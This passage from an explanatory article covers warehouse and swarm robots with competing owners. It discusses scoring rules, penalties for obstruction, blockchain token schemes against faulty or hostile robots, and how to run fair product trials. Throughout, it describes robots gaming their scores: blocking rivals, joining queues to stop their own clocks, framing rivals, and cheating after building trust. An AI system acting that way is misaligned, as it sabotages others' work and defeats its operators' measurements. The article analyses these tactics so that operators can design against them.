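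If the operator needs to compare the robots, it can stop a robot's clock while another robot blocks that one. When robot 1 parks in robot 2's way for about 17 minutes of an hour, robot 2 makes 39 picks in the remaining 43 minutes, which is still a rate of 54 an hour. Robot 1 makes 49 picks in the full hour, so it ranks five picks an hour behind robot 2 instead of ten ahead.

Under this rule, a slow robot could join a queue just to stop its clock. The operator should therefore stop the clock only when the controller's log shows that the robot had a job beyond the blockage and no other way to reach it. The correction changes only the score, and the aisle still delivers 88 items instead of 108.

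### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty deters obstruction if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is greater than the gain from obstructing. If each robot's score is its own picks minus its rival's, robot 1 gains 10 picks for each hour it parks. If the operator catches one such hour in four, the penalty must exceed 10/0.25 = 40 picks. If the operator also wrongly penalises 2% of hours without obstruction, a robot that never obstructs loses an average of 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 picks an hour at a 40-pick penalty.

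False alarms also weaken the deterrent, because a robot that doesn't park still has a 2% chance of a penalty, compared with 25% if it parks. The penalty must therefore exceed 10/(0.25 − 0.02), or about 43.5 picks.

| Chance of catching an hour with parking | Minimum penalty with no false alarms | Minimum penalty with 2% false alarms | Average cost to an innocent robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 picks | 125 picks | 2.5 picks an hour |
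| 25% | 40 picks | 43.5 picks | 0.9 picks an hour |
| 50% | 20 picks | 20.8 picks | 0.4 picks an hour |
| 90% | 11.1 picks | 11.4 picks | 0.2 picks an hour |

A single false penalty can change the result of a trial, even if the average effect of false penalties is small. In an eight-hour trial, a robot that hasn't interfered has about a 15% chance of receiving at least one. A 40-pick deduction lowers its rate by five picks an hour over the whole trial, enough to reverse a smaller real lead. The operator should check a second record before applying a penalty that could decide a contract.

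Relative scores also reward a robot for getting its rivals penalised. Suppose robot 2 gives up one pick to make it look as if robot 1 blocked it. If the operator believes this and deducts 40 picks from robot 1's result, robot 2's relative score rises by 39. Robot 2 gains on average if the trick works more than once in 40 attempts. Charging the penalised robot's company a fee instead of deducting picks removes this gain, provided the fee doesn't affect the ranking.

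A penalty changes behaviour only if someone responds to it. A robot whose policy no longer changes will keep parking in the way, however often its owner pays. The operator should therefore publish the penalties before the companies train their robots, and keep the right to remove a robot if its owner doesn't fix it. Letting first offences go unpunished is also risky, as the rise in minor offences in judo suggests.

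If jobs are plentiful, scoring each robot on its own picks makes penalties unnecessary and is cheaper than policing the aisle.

### Telling a foul from legitimate blocking

A contest organiser may want to allow some blocking, since defending in football or holding off a faster car is part of the game. Contact is easy to record but is a poor definition of a foul, because robots also touch by accident, and a robot can force a rival off course without touching it.

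A contact penalty can also make robots timid. Suppose a robot at the entrance to an aisle can wait and gain nothing, pass carefully and gain one pick, or push through and gain three. Pushing always causes contact, while passing carefully causes it only sometimes. These invented figures show which penalties make careful passing the best choice:

| Chance of contact when passing carefully | Penalty needed so that careful passing beats pushing | Penalty at which waiting beats careful passing |
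|---|---|---|
| 2%, quiet aisle | above 2 picks | above 50 picks |
| 40%, busy aisle | above 3.3 picks | above 2.5 picks |

In the quiet aisle, any penalty between about 2 and 50 picks makes careful passing the best option. No penalty achieves this in the busy aisle, because pushing remains better than careful passing if the penalty is below 3.3 picks, and careful passing becomes worse than not entering if it is above 2.5.

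The organiser can avoid this by penalising fault instead of contact. The organiser then has to define who has a right to the space. In a drone race, for example, the organiser could let the leader choose any line into a gate but penalise it for moving across once a rival is alongside. In a warehouse, a robot could have the right to stand at a shelf for as long as its job normally takes.

Operators will find it harder to establish which robot was at fault than whether two robots made contact, and robots may obstruct rivals while staying within the rules. For example, a limit of 30 seconds at each shelf allows a robot to block it for 29. The operator can look for this by comparing how long robots stay when a rival is waiting with how long they stay when none is.

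### Making robots pay to send information

Robots from several owners may have no trusted operator to score them. Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, developed a system that needs no such operator. They built it for a fixed group that may include Byzantine robots, which don't behave as intended because of a fault or an attack. They leave groups with different owners for later work. The robots jointly keep a blockchain, a shared record that no single robot can rewrite. A program stored on it, called a smart contract, handles payments in tokens.

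The robots' task was to estimate how much of a black-and-white floor was white. The correct answer was 25%, but harmful robots always reported 0%. The system worked like this:

1. Every robot received some tokens at the start and more at increasingly long intervals.
2. A robot paid 40 tokens to submit an estimate.
3. Once the contract had as many estimates as there were robots, it averaged them to get the first shared estimate.
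4. In later rounds, it rejected estimates too far from the current shared value and averaged the rest.
5. Robots whose estimates it accepted got their 40 tokens back and divided the tokens of the rejected ones.

If three of 16 robots have their estimates rejected, for example, the other 13 split 120 tokens, about nine each. Robots that keep sending false reports run out of tokens and can no longer submit anything.

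Strobel and colleagues tested the system with up to 24 real robots. With nine harmful robots, or 37.5% of the group, the largest share they tested, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points. In a separate test with 25% harmful robots, the median error stayed below 2.1 points, compared with more than 6.5 when they averaged all the readings without rejecting any.

The number of harmful robots the system can tolerate depends partly on how far an estimate can be from the shared value before the system rejects it. Strobel and colleagues give this limit as 20 percentage points, but Zakir and colleagues describe the same system with a limit of 10. The smaller figure fits the results better. If nine of 24 robots report 0% and the rest report 25%, the first average is 15.6%, so the false reports would pass a 20-point limit but not a 10-point one. If more than 40% of robots reported zero,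 the 10-point limit would also exclude the honest reports.

The system can also penalise honest robots. In one long simulation, two honest robots sent inaccurate estimates early on, before they had seen much of the floor, and received far fewer tokens than the other honest robots for the rest of the run. The system can't protect a group in which most of the robots are harmful, or in which a robot can create several identities.

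Tokens control only a robot's messages, so a robot with no tokens can't affect the shared estimate but can still park across an aisle. To use tokens against physical obstruction, the owners would have to require them for something the robot needs, such as access to the charger.

### Cheats that adapt and groups that anyone can join

*Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology* (2024) tested harmful robots that adapt to the rules. Robots jointly trained a model and earned tokens for useful contributions. Harmful robots could send good contributions first to build up tokens, then use those tokens to manipulate the model. They consistently earned more tokens than the honest robots, especially when there were at least three harmful robots. A robot with a good record may therefore still cheat later.

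Zakir and colleagues found another weakness. Anyone can read a smart contract, so harmful robots can find out how large an error it will accept. By reporting nine points below the shared estimate, just inside the 10-point limit, these robots gradually pulled the estimate towards zero. The system also failed when half the original group was harmful, even though every robot that joined later was honest.

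Zakir and colleagues instead let the robots vote on which members to remove. Each voter submits its own list of suspects, and a robot has to leave if at least half the lists name it. New members can't vote until they have contributed a minimum number of valid estimates, either one or ten in the experiments. Harmful robots can vote too, and in the experiments they voted against the honest robots with the most typical estimates.

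In the hardest simulation, 12 honest robots faced harmful ones that arrived in pairs after 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 minutes. Two more harmful robots replaced each robot that the group removed. When newcomers needed ten valid estimates before they could vote, the harmful share peaked at 80% but fell below a third in the last 15 minutes, when no more arrived. When newcomers needed only one estimate, harmful robots took over the whole group in some runs, using the voting system to remove honest members.

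Even with the longer probation, the group still removed some honest robots, particularly when harmful ones imitated normal reports. This happened partly because honest robots that agree with one another can look as if they are colluding. The researchers also tried the system on eight real robots, once in each of four set-ups. The number of robots fell in much the same way as in simulation, but four runs are too few to tell how often the system would fail.

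When robots sharing an aisle have different owners, the operator could give little weight to a new robot's complaints about others until that robot has a record at the site. The operator can publish what it forbids and keep only the times of its checks secret, because secret rules would be unfair to companies that have to pay penalties.

Owners can also pay robots to cooperate instead of punishing them when they don't. *A blockchain-based information market to incentivise cooperation in swarms of self-interested robots* (Van Calck, Pacheco and colleagues, 2023) proposes a market in which robots buy and sell information. A robot could then gain more by selling the location of food than by hiding it. But if the seller's score rises when a rival does worse, the price also has to compensate the seller for helping that rival.

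### Trying rival products side by side

If a buyer tests two robots in the same aisle and keeps the one that makes more picks, the trial becomes a contest for the contract and can favour a robot that obstructs the other. In an invented example, product A is slightly faster but tends to park in other robots' way.

| Trial | Product A, picks per robot | Product B, picks per robot | Apparent winner |
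|---|---|---|---|
| Each robot alone | 60 | 57 | A |
| One A beside one B | 49 | 37 | A |
| Two robots of the same product | 34 | 52 | B |

If the buyer plans to fill the aisle with one product, the last row matters most. Two robots of product B deliver 104 items an hour and two of product A deliver 68, which the buyer could not have learned from either of the other trials.

The buyer should therefore test products separately first, with as many robots of each as it plans to use. The products should take turns in randomly ordered blocks of time, with the same layout and the same kind of orders. Separate tests are especially important when the robots are still learning, because working alongside another product could teach them bad habits that affect their later results. They also suit a trial that will decide a large contract, since neither company can gain by slowing the other's robots.

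Separate tests can't show how a product behaves around robots from other companies. It may block them or mispredict their movements, and the two fleets may assign the right of way differently. A robot may also perform differently when it has a rival. The racing drones, for example, flew more slowly once their opponent had crashed. If the site will use both products, or already has an older fleet, the buyer needs a joint trial as well.

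In the joint trial, the buyer can set a fixed minimum number of picks for each product and another for the whole aisle. Ranking the products would bring back the incentive to obstruct. The trial should include hours with too few orders to keep every robot busy, because a robot then has more to gain from blocking. It should also include some hours beside a neutral partner, as in the three-run test.

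The contract should give the buyer access to position and job logs and require the companies to report every software change during the trial. It should also say who must act if a robot keeps obstructing others, because VDA 5050 doesn't divide responsibility between the site's operator and the robots' manufacturers. The buyer can ask what reward each company used in training and whether training included other companies' robots. Without the right to request retraining, the buyer may be able to measure obstruction but unable to make the company fix it.
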